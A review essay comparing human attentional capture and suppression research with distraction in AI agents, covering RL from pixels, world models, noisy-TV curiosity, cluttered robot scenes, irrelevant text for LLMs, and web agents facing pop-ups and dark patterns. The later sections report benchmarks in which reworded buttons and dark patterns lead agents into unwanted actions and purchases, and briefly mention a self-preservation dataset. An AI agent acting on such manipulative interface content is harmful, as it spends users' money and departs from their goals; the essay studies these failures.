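Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman proposed in 2002 that two networks control attention, a view summarized in *The effect of spatial attention on saccadic adaptation* (2025). The dorsal network, which includes the frontal eye fields (FEF) and parts of the parietal lobe, directs attention according to the current goal. The ventral network lies mainly in the right hemisphere and includes the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Researchers often call the ventral network a circuit breaker because it interrupts the dorsal network's influence on visual areas when something unexpected but relevant appears.

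Researchers usually study this with a task devised by Michael Posner, in which an arrow predicts the side where a target will appear. In the version Woodman describes, the arrow is correct 80 per cent of the time. On the other trials, the target appears on the opposite side and the person has to reorient. The target's location is unexpected, but the target is still what the person was looking for. The evidence for a circuit breaker therefore comes mostly from surprising events that matter to the task, and is less informative about how the ventral network responds to an irrelevant flash.

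The networks are also less separate than they first seemed, since many studies have found that both contribute to goal-driven and stimulus-driven shifts of attention. Optical recordings of brain activity in *Neural dynamics of visuospatial endogenous attention* (2026) suggest that the ventral network is involved in both hemispheres even when people shift attention voluntarily.

A brain that nothing could interrupt would be worse off. A driver looking for a street name needs to notice a lorry pulling out, even though it is irrelevant to the search. In the driving-simulator experiments that Woodman describes, people braked about 20 per cent faster in an emergency when they were not talking on the phone, and days of practice did not reduce the interference from phone conversations. People also often miss objects that don't match what they are looking for. This effect, called inattentional blindness,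 is probably the nearest human counterpart to an agent's over-narrow focus.

*Causal evidence for learning-dependent frontal lobe contributions to cognitive control* (Muhle-Karbe, Jiang and Egner, 2018) argues, in relation to the prefrontal cortex, that the brain must prioritize input by its relevance to the task, but must also regulate how strongly it does so because too much prioritization is harmful.

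Salience is useful for noticing unexpected events because the brain can register that something stands out before identifying it. The drawback is that people sometimes attend to things that don't matter. A needless glance usually takes a fraction of a second, whereas missing an oncoming lorry can be fatal, so it makes sense to tolerate many needless glances. The number worth tolerating depends on how often unexpected events matter in a given environment, so a security guard should be easier to interrupt than a proofreader.

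### What scalp recordings can show about suppression

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which researchers average over many trials to isolate the response to a display. Each half of the brain mainly processes the opposite side of the visual field, so researchers compare electrodes at the back of the head on the side opposite an object with those on the same side. If the person attends to the object, the voltage on the opposite side is usually more negative from about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the display appears. This difference is called the N2pc, and Hickey and colleagues used it as evidence for capture in their 2006 experiment. A distractor can also make the voltage on the opposite side more positive. Researchers call this signal the distractor positivity, or PD, and usually interpret it as suppression of the distractor.

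According to *Learning Modulates Early Encephalographic Responses to Distracting Stimuli* (2025), the PD can appear anywhere from 100 to 500 milliseconds after the display. Researchers tend to treat an early PD as suppression that prevents capture, and a late one as recovery after capture. Sawaki and Luck based their signal suppression hypothesis partly on an early PD.

In *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors*, McDonald, Tay and Carson (2025) tested whether that early signal reflects suppression. They first repeated Sawaki and Luck's experiment, in which people look for a particular letter among eight and ignore one in an odd colour. The odd letter produced a positivity that began 118 milliseconds after the display, about 100 milliseconds before the N2pc to the target. The researchers then asked 27 new people to look *for* the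 odd-coloured letter. If the positivity reflected suppression, it should have disappeared, because people don't suppress what they are looking for.

The early positivity was still there, but only when the letter was in the upper half of the display. It measured 0.31 microvolts, close to the 0.38 microvolts for an ignored letter in the same half. It was undetectable in the lower half. McDonald and colleagues had expected this, because the N2pc is larger for objects in the lower half and can cancel a small positive signal. They conclude that the early positivity reflects salience.

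The reversed task makes this a strong test, although the conclusion depends on half of the display. The positivity for the ignored letter also lasted until about 235 milliseconds, and McDonald and colleagues accept that its later part could reflect suppression. The same results are hard for Theeuwes to explain, because the ignored letter stood out but produced no N2pc. But a missing N2pc is weaker evidence than a clear one, because signals of opposite sign can cancel.

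*Signal suppression makes search less effortful* (2025) interprets the early positivity as a sign of suppression, partly because it is larger and earlier for more salient distractors. But the same would be true of a signal that only registered salience, so this finding doesn't show whether the positivity reflects suppression or salience.

The evidence for later suppression is better. McDonald and colleagues point to a second positivity, in the time range of the N2pc, that changes with the instructions even when the object stays the same. It tends to appear when the distractor is much more salient than the target. *Broadband high-frequency activity initializes distractor suppression* (2025) reports a PD that emerged 300 milliseconds after the display, in a task where the distractor also made people less accurate. That fits suppression that began only after people had at least partly processed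 the distractor, but it doesn't show that suppression can prevent capture.

### Recordings from the frontal eye field

Scalp recordings can't show which neurons produce a signal. In *Prefrontal control of visual distraction*, Cosman and colleagues (2018) recorded simultaneously from prefrontal neurons and the scalp while monkeys searched a display with a salient distractor. Both recordings showed a suppressed response to the distractor, and the suppression appeared first in the prefrontal cortex. Only the neurons that helped to select the target showed it, which suggests that the same mechanism selects targets and suppresses distractors.

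Cosman and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that their results resolved the debate over how the brain prevents distraction. An earlier signal in one area may cause a later one in another, but both could also depend on a third area. To test the causal claim, experimenters would have to alter the prefrontal activity and see whether the monkeys became easier to distract.

In *Diverse neuronal activity patterns contribute to the control of distraction*, Sapountzis, Antoniadou and Gregoriou (2025) recorded neurons in two monkeys trained to find a target among eight objects, one of which sometimes had an odd colour. The monkeys looked first at the odd-coloured object on only about 1.5 per cent of trials, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random search. They also found the target faster when the odd-coloured object was present, as people did in some of the capture-probe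 experiments.

On average, FEF neurons responded 10.6 per cent less to the odd-coloured distractor than to an ordinary one, and LIP neurons 4.3 per cent less. As with the letter reports, the difference could have come from a boost for the target's colour. To check, Sapountzis and colleagues kept the odd object and its two neighbours the same but changed the colours elsewhere so that the object no longer stood out. FEF neurons still responded 8.4 per cent less to the object when it stood out than when it didn't, while LIP neurons showed no difference. The FEF result is better evidence for suppression than the early PD.

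The averages hid variation, which may be why earlier studies of these areas had reported only suppression. About 37 per cent of the FEF recordings showed a weaker response to the odd-coloured distractor, but 14 per cent showed a stronger one. In both areas, one group of neurons first responded more to it and then less. Although the monkeys ignored the distractor, their brains still represented its location. A computer could work out that location from the activity in either area with over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

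FEF responses to both the odd-coloured distractor and ordinary distractors were lower on trials when the monkeys found the target quickly. Quick searches may therefore depend on weaker responses to distractors in general, not just to the odd-coloured one.

Sapountzis and colleagues also argue that the monkeys had learned to suppress any odd colour, because the odd colour varied from trial to trial. But the odd object was always red among green, green among red or yellow among blue, so a monkey that knew the target's colour could in principle have predicted the odd one.

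The neurons that responded more at first and less later are a good fit for the signal suppression hypothesis, but, as Sapountzis and colleagues acknowledge, they also fit rapid disengagement. An experiment to tell the two apart would have to establish whether the early response reflects a shift of attention or only detection of an odd colour.

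## The case that agents are captured by whatever dominates their input

An agent that learns to control a robot from camera images has only rewards to learn from, and starts without the task signal that biases the competition between stimuli in the brain. If whatever dominates the input can capture a machine's attention, it should capture these agents most easily.

### Control from pixels

In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) added visual distractions to the DeepMind Control Suite, a popular set of simulated robot tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The background is normally plain and static, so almost every change in the image relates to the task. Stone and colleagues kept the physics the same but played videos of real scenes behind the robot, varied the colours of objects and moved the camera.

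The agents learned with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, with and without random cropping. Cropping shifts the training images slightly so that the network can't depend on exact pixel positions. The RAD method uses one crop of each image, and DrQ averages over two. The table shows average scores over six tasks, out of a possible 1,000, for agents trained and tested with moving distractors. The easy level has four videos and slight camera and colour changes. The medium level has eight videos and doubles the camera and colour changes.

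| Algorithm | No distractors | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 270 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 199 | 89 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 343 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 265 | 102 |

At the medium level, the agents barely beat a "blind" control whose camera pointed away from the robot.

The videos account for only part of this collapse. With only the easy level's videos added, QT-Opt with RAD kept 87 per cent of its clean score, compared with 80 per cent with only the camera changes and 97 per cent with only the colour changes. If these losses were independent, the three together would leave 68 per cent of the score, but they left 42 per cent. The camera and colour changes also alter how the robot looks, and the agent needs to see the robot to do the task, so only the videos are strictly distractors.

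Nothing lured these agents into doing something else, either. They failed to learn the task, and their scores don't show why.

### Why a moving background can crowd out a small object

Work on world models offers an explanation. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next, so an agent can practise inside it instead of in the real environment. Dreamer, a widely used design, compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state, then predicts how this state will change and what reward will follow. The network learns slowly from rewards alone, so Dreamer also learns to reconstruct the image from the latent state.

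The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, includes the reconstruction error summed over all pixels:

reconstruction loss = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the true value of pixel *i* and x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed value. The sum gives relevant pixels no extra weight. If an object covers 200 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and the average error is 1 per pixel on both the object and the background, the object supplies 2 per cent of the loss. Reconstructing it perfectly would lower the loss by 200, while reducing the background error by 3 per cent would lower it by 294. A network with limited room in its latent state will therefore tend to use it for the background, even if the object is a ball the agent has to catch.

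This argument assumes that the network's error is equal across the image. A blank wall may fill most of the image, but the network soon learns to reproduce it, and most of the remaining loss then comes from the object. A background crowds out the object only if it keeps changing in ways that are hard to compress.

In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation by changing what the network had to reconstruct. Their Segmentation Dreamer reconstructs the image with everything blanked out except task-relevant objects, such as the robot's body. The mask marking these objects can come from the simulator or from a segmentation model, which outlines objects in images. The segmentation model needed only one to ten examples.

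Ordinary Dreamer failed at all six control tasks when videos of driving cars played in the background. Segmentation Dreamer, given exact masks, did about as well on most of them as ordinary Dreamer does without distractors. It did worse on a task in which a cheetah-like robot has to run, probably because the mask left out the ground. Adding the ground to the mask narrowed the gap.

Segmentation Dreamer needs the mask only during training, and the agent still receives the whole image, including the video. Kim and colleagues also tried blanking out the background in the agent's input. The table compares the two versions, using masks estimated from a single example.

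| Task | Mask applied to reconstruction only | Mask applied to input as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 730 | 565 |
| Cartpole swing-up, rare rewards | 521 | 457 |
| Cheetah run | 619 | 524 |
| Hopper stand | 846 | 689 |
| Reacher | 597 | 642 |
| Walker run | 730 | 589 |

Removing the video from the agents' input worsened scores on five of the six tasks, because a faulty mask could then hide part of the robot. Each score averages only four runs, and some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Still, the agents evidently could act well with a video filling much of their input, as long as training had not pushed the network to encode it. The video harms plain Dreamer by dominating the training loss.

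This is strong evidence, because changing the reconstruction target largely fixed the problem. But the method works only when someone can say in advance what matters.

### The noisy-TV problem

Unpredictable input causes a different problem for agents that explore out of "curiosity". In many environments, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random will hardly ever find one. A common remedy is to give the agent a bonus for surprise. A network predicts the next observation, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the error and the bonus shrink, which encourages the agent to go somewhere new.

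Suppose the room has a television showing random static. If each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the network trains. The error for the rest of the room falls towards zero. Eventually the agent gets a larger bonus from watching the television than from anything else, so it keeps watching.

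Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Their agent had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze that contained a television, and one of the agent's actions switched the television to a random channel. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after longer training.

Most proposed fixes change what the bonus rewards. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues suggested that the agent predict only the image features that help identify the action it just took. This excludes static that the agent can't influence, but not a television with a remote control, because a change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button. In random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed later in 2018, the agent predicts what a fixed, randomly initialized network will output for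 an image the agent has already received. Each image has one right answer, so the error can shrink as such images become familiar. An older idea, from Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to reward improvement in prediction, which static can't provide for long.

The noisy television is a poor example of attentional capture in the strict sense. An agent that earns a bonus for surprise is rewarded for watching the most reliable source of surprise, even though its designers wanted it to find the goal. The television also doesn't have to be large or bright, as long as its content is unpredictable.

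### Robots in clutter

More recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Many of these models build on networks trained on large collections of images and text, so we might expect them to tell a spoon from a screwdriver.

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) placed up to twelve household objects around the target in simulated tasks such as lifting a can or putting a spoon on a towel. They left out objects that would make the instruction ambiguous and scenes in which the target was more than half hidden. Across 6,000 scenes, success rates fell from 71 to 47 per cent for the model π0, from 74 to 48 per cent for CogACT, and from 59 to 24 per cent for SpatialVLA.

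Rasouli and colleagues also measured clutter independently of the robots' failures, which is unusual in this literature. They used feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision that reflects how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across an image. Their measure combined the robot's view with one from above. Success generally fell as this measure rose, both in simulation and on a real arm, but stayed roughly stable as the number of objects increased beyond five.

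This is the best robot evidence that a busy input is harmful in itself, but other results from the same study fit that claim less well. π0 touched a distractor in 84 per cent of scenes, so some failures may have occurred because objects were physically in the way. CogACT and π0 had trained on the same data and had nearly equal success rates, yet only about 45 per cent of CogACT's successes were in scenes where π0 also succeeded. If the clutter itself determined the outcome, the two models should have succeeded in more of the same scenes. In some failures, the robot confused particular objects, for example picking up a screwdriver instead of a spoon.

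Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, added up to eighteen distractors, comparing ones that resembled the target with arbitrary ones. They report that failures occurred mostly with the similar distractors. Moderate clutter helped slightly when a robot had to put a carrot on a plate, perhaps because the models had trained on scenes full of objects.

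Tests with altered backgrounds are even harder to reconcile with dominance. The benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) takes models trained on standard scenes and tests them on altered ones. According to *DIVA* (2026), it includes 1,076 variants with new background textures and 1,525 with new layouts, in which there are extra objects or the target has moved. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a model that succeeded on 93.3 per cent of the background variants, 82.1 per cent of the layout variants and 69.7 per cent of those with a new camera position. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports robust performance when the background and layout change, without any training on such changes.

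A background usually fills far more of the image than an extra bowl does, but the model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* handled the background better. In the layout failures that *LIBERO-Plus* describes, the robot mistook a nearby object for the plate it was looking for.

The remaining weakness may again come from the training objective. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) argues that training a model only to produce the right movements does not preserve its ability to match words to objects. A model trained with only one graspable object on the table can get every movement right without matching the object to its name.

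### Irrelevant text

Plain text has no brightness or movement, so researchers have mostly varied how much of it is irrelevant. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built GSM-IC from 100 school arithmetic problems that the models of the time could solve. They made many versions of each problem, each with one irrelevant sentence added. One problem is to work out how much Maria will spend on soap in a year, and the added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months.

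When Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 95 to 72.4 per cent after a sentence was added to each problem. The fall was much larger when the sentence was on the topic of the problem (63.1 per cent correct) than when it was off topic (80.7 per cent), which suggests that the sentence's resemblance to the problem matters as well as its presence. Average accuracy is a better measure than the share of problems solved in every version tested, which was only 6 per cent. Each problem had about forty versions, and a model with a 95 per cent chance of solving each one independently would solve all forty only about 13 per cent of the time.

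Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark called GSM-DC that controls the amount of irrelevant material more precisely. They represent each problem as a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and each link shows how one quantity depends on another. The solution is a path through the graph. They then add distractor quantities that are not on this path, and so can't change the answer, and turn the whole graph into sentences in shuffled order.

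On problems that take five steps to solve, raising the number of distractors from one to fifteen cut the accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta from 43 to 19 per cent and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 26 to 2 per cent. These scores require every intermediate step to be correct, and the accuracy of the models' final answers fell less. Yang and colleagues report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta that rises from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. But Grok-3-Beta's error rate on the five-step problems rose from 57 to 81 per cent, which implies an exponent of only about 0.13, so the formula fits these results loosely at best.

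GSM-DC shows a clear effect of the number of irrelevant sentences, but only for hard negatives. Its irrelevant sentences mention the same kinds of shops and campuses as the relevant ones and have the same grammar. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure, in which models overlook a statement they need because irrelevant ones surround it.

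A better test of stimulus-driven capture uses material unrelated to the task. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a factual question. The model became more likely to output that word next. They found this effect, which they called contextual entrainment, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. It is probably the purest case of a stimulus acting on a language model regardless of the task, but it is usually too weak to change the answer. Distracting words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and became 10 to 100 times more likely, so even at the top of these ranges they reached only about 10 per cent. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning also had some influence.

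*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from recent models. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. In one condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "Old data", came before the problem.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
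|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

The largest cut from Shakespeare was about 66 per cent, for gpt-oss-120b on a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on them fell from 78.3 to 57.6 per cent. The models showed no sign of confusing the plays with the problem. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues inspected, Qwen3-32B occasionally mentioned the plays, dismissed them as irrelevant and carried on.

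The main difference was that the models checked their work less. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B used only 12 per cent fewer tokens than usual to reach its first candidate answer, but did 36 per cent less reasoning after that. To test whether the plays caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases when no irrelevant text preceded the problem, and in 46 per cent when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare did. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the added text.

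Resemblance seems to matter little to this effect. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the two models they tested reasoned only slightly less than they had after Shakespeare and were nearly as accurate. But the models didn't select anything from the plays, so in the psychologists' terms the effect looks more like a filtering cost than capture.

### Amount is not salience

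Most of these experiments vary the amount of irrelevant input rather than its salience. The two can move in opposite directions, as Theeuwes argued about Bacon and Egeth's mixed shapes. Each object that Rasouli and colleagues added to the table made the scene more cluttered but probably made the other objects less conspicuous. Similarly, in a prompt with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare and one mathematics problem, the problem stands out.

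Shi and colleagues came close to testing salience when they varied the number in the irrelevant sentence. Some numbers were similar in size to those in the problem, while others were very different, such as a shoe size of 5,000. If standing out were what mattered, the unusual numbers should have been more distracting. They were slightly less distracting, with 74.6 per cent of answers correct, compared with 70.2 per cent for the ordinary numbers.

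In one experiment, Stone and colleagues varied how visible a background scene was while keeping its area the same. They trained agents with the plain background, then tested them with an unfamiliar scene blended in at different strengths. Scores fell as the scene became more visible, but even the best agents lost half their score when it made up less than a tenth of the blend, a level a person would find faint. Whether the scene moved made no apparent difference, although movement should make it more salient. When agents trained with such scenes from the start, moving scenes led to higher scores than still ones, perhaps because the agents saw more variety.

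Unfamiliarity explains these results better than salience does. An agent that has only ever seen one background can't have learned that backgrounds don't matter, so even a faint change can disrupt its behavior. A change that looks faint to a person may still be large for a network, but testing this would require a measure of salience computed from the agent's own input, and Stone and colleagues had only the blending strength.

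The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than this reading makes. Even when nothing in the input stands out, a large, changing background can dominate what a world model learns to encode, and a long irrelevant passage can make a language model stop checking early.

To test salience itself, an experiment would have to keep the amount of irrelevant material constant. The railway's Venice banner, for example, could have the same size, position and wording on every page, but be red on some and the timetable's grey on others. The agents would need equal experience with both versions, and the researchers would have to measure the contrast in the agents' input beforehand. If the red banner still caused more wrong bookings than the grey one, its salience would be the likely reason.

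## The case that agents are captured by what resembles their task or their user

If agents are captured by what resembles their task or their user, the Saturday fare from Linz to Vienna should mislead the booking agent far more often than the flashing banner. Some of the evidence on clutter and irrelevant text suggests this. Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems did more harm when they were on the problem's topic, and robots picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon.

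Folk and Remington similarly predicted that a useless cue captures a person's attention if it shares a property with what the person is looking for. The prediction for agents has two parts, because an agent has a task to complete and a user to obey, and a distractor may resemble either.

### Hard negatives in text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of similar and dissimilar distractors on the same questions. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from eleven datasets, which cover answering from documents, reasoning, social bias and other undesirable behaviour, and customer service with tools. Each question appears without distractors and after each of three kinds: documents on random subjects, random conversations between other people and a chatbot, and hard negatives, which look relevant to the question but do not help answer it.

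All seven models tested did worst with hard negatives. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 in the clean condition. Its average fell by 9.0 per cent with random documents, 19.6 per cent with random chats and 38.3 per cent with hard negatives.

These averages need some care, because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

One very low score can drag down a harmonic mean, because its reciprocal is very large. Scores of 90 and 10, for example, have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of only 18. The largest fall in the study, 80.6 per cent, was for a small model that scored 0.8 on one dataset. The ordinary average of its eleven scores fell by 45 per cent. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary averages fell by 8, 16 and 29 per cent. Hard negatives still cause the largest fall in the ordinary average for all seven models, so that result doesn't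 depend on the choice of average.

The results for single datasets are more varied. The table shows six of Gemini-2.5-Pro's eleven scores.

| Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG (answers spread over several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| BBEH-Mini (logic) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
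| TauBench Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Survival Instinct (signs of a drive for self-preservation) | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |

In the last two rows, hard negatives did no more harm than random text, and on Survival Instinct they did much less than random chats. Other models had different weak points. Hard negatives cut the mathematics score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 76.0 to 41.4. Resemblance is evidently a large risk on many tasks, but not on every task for every model.

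Some of the harm may come from deception rather than distraction. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives for the reasoning and bias questions, following a prompt that suggested typical pitfalls and "near-miss reasoning". A later filter checked whether each distractor was "factually false and distinct from the correct answer". A model that adopts a plausible but wrong argument has been misled, but it has stayed on its task. This concern is weaker for MultihopRAG, because its hard negatives came with the original dataset and scores on it fell as sharply as on any other dataset.

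Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text is enough to make models misbehave, and cite the fall on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 as an example. That fall occurred with hard negatives, while the score with random documents was still 90.0.

They also measured resemblance separately. A sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, scored how similar each distractor was to its question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models reasoned for longer. The score doesn't depend on whether the distractor did any harm, so it avoids the circularity that has troubled research on salience. But the analysis pools all three kinds of distractor, and hard negatives probably make up most of the similar ones, so similar distractors may differ from the rest in other ways too.

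When Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractor and kept the total length constant, mixtures that included hard negatives did more harm than those without, so length doesn't explain the result. The longer reasoning also contrasts with the effect of 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, which made models stop early. It may take a model more reasoning to determine whether a similar-looking document is relevant than to rule out a play.

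As agents with a document search and a calculator, the models did better than before in the clean condition but worse with any of the distractors. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on their tools too readily, and that errors picked up at one step carried over into later ones.

### Pop-ups and reworded buttons

Ma and colleagues ran the first broad test of distraction on screens, using ten models that have long been superseded. Each model received a goal and one of 1,198 simulated screenshots, and had to choose the next action. On average, the models followed the distractor between 7 and 28 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed 2 per cent of the fake search results, 7 per cent of the pop-ups, 8 per cent of the fake products and 19 per cent of the misleading chat messages. Of these distractors, the chat messages most resembled a user's instructions. But the chat task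 was also by far the hardest, and GPT-4o chose a correct action in only a quarter of those scenes.

A small follow-up by Ma and colleagues comes closer to testing resemblance alone. They reworded the button that accepts a pop-up's offer so that its label also made sense as a step towards the user's goal. GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5 to 39 per cent. The pop-up's text still explained what the button did, but the models often ignored it.

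This looks like the spatial-cueing result in people. However, the test covered only eight goals, and a label that misdescribes its button is deceptive. Another version left the accepting button unchanged and gave the rejecting button emotional wording like "Cruelly Leave". That raised GPT-4o's rate to 33 per cent, even though the wording was unrelated to the user's goal. A weaker model, GLM-4v, already followed 60 per cent of the pop-ups and followed no more of them when the accepting button matched its goal.

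### Dark patterns, and a comparison with people

Later studies use dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices they didn't intend to make. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) uses a browser extension to insert such designs into 55 real websites during use. Five agents and 29 people did ordinary tasks on these sites, such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus. The people thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them believed the manipulative designs belonged to the websites.

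People avoided 67.5 per cent of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent. The table gives avoidance rates for some of the designs. Three of the agents used the Browser Use program, which supplies both a screenshot and the page's HTML code. The other two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked from screenshots alone.

| Design | People | Browser Use agents | Screenshot-only agents |
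|---|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy (the company's preferred option is the prominent button) | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |
| Fake social proof (invented popularity or reviews) | 91% | 93–94% | 93% |
| Pop-up ad | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Disguised ad | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
| Trick wording (such as double negatives) | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Preselection (an extra already ticked) | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
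| Hidden information (a fee shown only after a click) | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |

The top row is evidence against the idea that whatever stands out captures an agent. A false hierarchy makes the unwanted option more prominent, yet the agents almost never chose it. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much that option stood out in the agents' input, but the agents chose disguised ads far more often. A disguised ad is close to a hard negative, because it looks like a working part of the site. One example was a sponsored button on a pizza website that offered to start the customer's order.

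The bottom two rows show a different kind of failure. An agent that leaves a box ticked, or never opens the notice about a fee, has missed something that mattered to the user rather than selected something irrelevant. This is closer to over-narrow focus than to capture, so an overall avoidance rate mixes failures that the rival readings would explain in opposite ways.

Pop-ups and disguised ads gave opposite results for the two kinds of agent. In the agents' recorded sessions, Guo and colleagues found that many of the pop-ups had a faint close button, hard to see in a screenshot but easy to find in the HTML, where Browser Use marked it with a box. With disguised ads, Browser Use sometimes drew its box around the button and left out the small word "Advertisement" above it, while the screenshot-only agents received both together. So what an item resembles depends on how the surrounding program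 presents the page to the model.

These comparisons use about thirty trials per design for each agent. After correction for the number of comparisons, no single design showed a statistically significant difference between two agents or between an agent and people. The explanation from the recordings is plausible, but it needs a larger test.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that agents were much more susceptible to dark patterns than people. It used 600 generated tasks and 100 taken from real websites. In the generated tasks, the dark patterns succeeded against agents 60 to 79 per cent of the time and against people 31 per cent of the time. The agents completed at least 98.7 per cent of the tasks on versions of the same pages without dark patterns, so the tasks themselves were easy for them. The dark-pattern rate on those clean pages was zero, but this is less informative, since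 an agent can't buy an extra item that the page no longer adds.

People did about equally badly in the two studies, so it is the agents' results that need explaining. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each generated task and used its results to make the dark pattern harder to resist. This could favour tricks that work on agents in particular, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because dark patterns from real websites still succeeded 55 to 71 per cent of the time against agents and 33 per cent against people.

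The studies disagree most about social proof. Agents in *SusBench* avoided it about 93 per cent of the time, whereas it succeeded against agents in *DECEPTICON* between 60 and 94 per cent of the time. The difference may come from the tasks. In the *SusBench* example, the claim of popularity promotes a free trial that the user never asked about. *DECEPTICON* gave agents tasks such as buying the best air fryer, where reviews and popularity seem relevant to the choice. If so, the difference supports the resemblance reading, because social proof works mainly when it appears to answer the agent's question.

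In one session from the air-fryer task, a pop-up urged shoppers to buy "Air Fryer B" before it disappeared forever. With a small reasoning budget, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and bought a different model. With a large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought Air Fryer B. However, the request was so vague that this purchase did not clearly depart from what the user wanted.

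### Why better agents can do worse

These dark patterns worked more often on more capable models. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL. From the smallest to the largest, the dark patterns' success rate rose from 38.5 to 73.7 per cent, while the share of tasks completed rose from 11.7 to 38.6 per cent. A larger reasoning budget raised the dark patterns' success rate on Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37.6 to 71.2 per cent, but made no clear difference for OpenAI's o3.

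A weak agent may avoid a trap only because it never reaches it. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, using four websites of their own where they could switch each dark pattern on or off. With one dark pattern switched on, six agents fell for it 41 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 12 per cent for Agent-E to 72 per cent for Skyvern. Skyvern was among the best at completing tasks, and the agents that fell for the fewest dark patterns were among the worst.

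To find out why, Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts in which a weaker agent had avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. Few of these agents had avoided it on purpose. Most had got stuck at an obstacle or had given up before they reached the dark pattern. For example, an agent that never checks out can't buy an unwanted warranty.

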